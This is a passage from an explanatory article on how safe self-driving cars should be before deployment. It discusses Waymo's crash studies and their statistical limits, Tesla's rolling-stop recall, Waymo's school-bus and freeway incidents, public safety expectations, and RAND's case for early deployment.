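Waymo also compares its actual crashes with those of ordinary drivers. Its main peer-reviewed study, by Kusano and colleagues at the company, covers 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025. Another study, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compares liability claims over 25.3 million miles.

| | Waymo's crash study | Insurance study |
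|---|---|---|
| Miles | 56.7 million | 25.3 million |
| Compared with | Human crash rates in the same areas | Claims against insured human drivers |
| Crashes with serious injuries | 85% fewer | Not measured |
| Pedestrian crashes with injuries | 92% fewer | Not measured |
| Cyclist crashes with injuries | 82% fewer | Not measured |
| Property damage claims | Not measured | 88% fewer |
| Bodily injury claims | Not measured | 92% fewer |

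These figures vary in precision. For injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, Kusano and colleagues found a 96% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%. Serious injuries are rarer, so the range for them is much wider. The insurance study counted two bodily injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance. If the automated fleet's true average were seven claims over that distance, it would still have two or fewer about 3% of the time, so the true reduction could plausibly be as low as 73%.

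Deaths are rarer still. American drivers have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect human drivers to have fewer than one in 56.7 million miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated how far an automated fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. If human drivers have r deaths per mile, a fleet with the same rate has an e^(−rm) chance of no deaths in m miles. That chance falls to 5% when rm is about 3. At the rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would need to drive 275 million miles.

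The matching is also open to dispute. Robotaxi companies have to report even minor crashes, while NHTSA estimates that people don't report about a third of their injury crashes to police. Adding these crashes raises the human rate by about half. If a fleet had 30 injury crashes and police recorded 100 for human drivers over the same distance, the reduction would be 70% before the correction and 80% after it, so the result can depend substantially on this estimate.

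Crash rates also depend on location, so Waymo's researchers adjust the human rate for where its cars drive. A robotaxi in busy city centers would be expected to have more crashes per mile than a commuter in a suburb of the same county. The cars drove most of those miles on city streets, so the results provide little evidence about freeways. Crash counts can also include vehicles that were not at fault. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. A count of vehicles in fatal crashes would include the Waymo, though no careful driver in its place could have avoided the crash.

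The biggest gap in these comparisons is that they measure Waymo against the average driver, including drunk drivers, while the legal standard is a careful driver. A reduction as large as 85% is probably large enough for Waymo to beat careful drivers too, but the crash records can't establish that directly. The Department for Transport also cautions that the results come from one operator and may not apply to others or to Britain.

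### Cars that picked up human habits

Hardly anyone stops completely at every stop sign. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, more than 95% of people creep through, though that figure should be treated with caution. Tesla built the habit into its driver-assistance software, which could roll through four-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if the speed limit was low and it detected no cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and switched the feature off. The company knew of no crashes caused by the feature, and Musk insisted there had been no safety issue.

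NHTSA refused to accept the custom even though the feature included conditions meant to keep it safe. Negligence law usually doesn't accept common traffic violations either. Under the British draft, vehicles should also obey speed limits and road signs. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), the technology industry's response, calls for the principles to be applied flexibly and in context.

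Some human driving habits are harder to condemn, such as moving firmly into a gap. This is legal, and a car that hesitates at every junction can provoke other drivers into dangerous overtaking. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo had made its cars more assertive because those that yielded too readily struggled in crowded streets. But assertive driving can easily become illegal. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver. A state law in force since July 2026 lets officers send the company a notice instead.

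American drivers must also stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. By December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about twenty cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses, several after Waymo had updated its software. NHTSA had already opened an investigation after a similar incident in Atlanta, and Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars.

Annual surveys of school bus drivers suggest that Americans illegally pass stopped buses about 40 million times in a school year, or about 12 times for every million miles they drive. Waymo's rate may well be lower, but a fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses its cars encountered.

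Even a lower rate might not have satisfied Austin. The district's police said that 98% of drivers who received one ticket for passing a bus never received another, while Waymo's cars kept repeating the mistake. One update should have corrected the whole fleet, but the first did not work and left the fault in every car.

According to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*, Waymo recalled 3,900 cars in June 2026 because its software could take them into closed freeway construction zones. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a closed zone. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended driverless freeway rides elsewhere in the country. Waymo claims on its website that its cars have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. California still did not let that average make up for a failure that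 careful drivers would rarely commit, although it banned the cars only from freeways, where the problem had appeared.

### How much safer the public wants cars to be

Surveys suggest that many people want automated vehicles to be safer than a careful human driver. In a 2019 study in China, Liu and colleagues found that respondents would tolerate self-driving cars if they were about four to five times as safe as human drivers. About half hoped the traffic risk would be a hundred times lower than today's.

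Part of the explanation may be that most people think they drive better than average. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan argued in 2021 that this belief raises the level of safety people demand from automated vehicles. Someone who believes he crashes half as often as the average driver will think a car 30% safer than average would put him in more danger than driving himself. He may be wrong about his driving, but he can't tell his own risk from an average.

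In workshops for the British government, people accepted the "careful and competent driver" standard more readily once they understood that it was above average. Many found the phrase ambiguous, and they described good driving in terms of behavior rather than statistics. Greater safety may not resolve other objections. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (2026) reports a YouGov poll in which 73% of British respondents were uncomfortable about riding in a driverless car and more than 60% expected driverless vehicles to harm jobs.

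### Whether slightly safer is good enough

RAND has made the best-known argument for accepting a smaller improvement over human drivers. In 2017, Kalra and Groves compared allowing automated cars once they caused 10% fewer deaths per mile than people with waiting until they caused 75% or 90% fewer. They simulated hundreds of possible futures, varying how fast the cars spread and improved. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all of them, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over thirty years.

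Germany's ethics commission on automated driving set a similar minimum the same year. Open Road Law Blog's *Driverless vehicles will be here as soon as they are safe enough* (2019) quotes the commission's rule that automated systems may be licensed only if they cause less harm than human drivers, a "positive balance of risks".

As with the tools for reading scans, the case for early deployment weakens if the early version delays a better one, and on the roads even a short delay could cancel the early gains. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on the roads and automated cars take over a fifth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 800 lives a year, or 8,000 over the ten years it might take to develop cars that are 90% safer. The better cars would save 7,200 a year, so if a public backlash against early crashes delayed them by fifteen months, the delay would cancel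 out the 8,000 lives saved. The Austin and California cases make such a backlash plausible, but early deployment might also bring the better cars sooner, by letting them learn from millions of real miles.

A fleet could also cut total deaths while killing more cyclists, which the British draft would try to prevent.

*Ten Times Safer*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects the careful human driver as too low a bar because human driving killed more than 40,000 Americans in 2023. That figure covers all drivers, so it is stronger evidence against using the average driver as the standard than against using the careful one. The article proposes that automated vehicles be ten times safer than people overall and no worse than people in any condition in which they operate, so that a company could not use good results elsewhere to hide dangerous driving in one neighborhood. A company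 whose cars drove worse than people in fog would have to fix them or keep them parked until the fog cleared.
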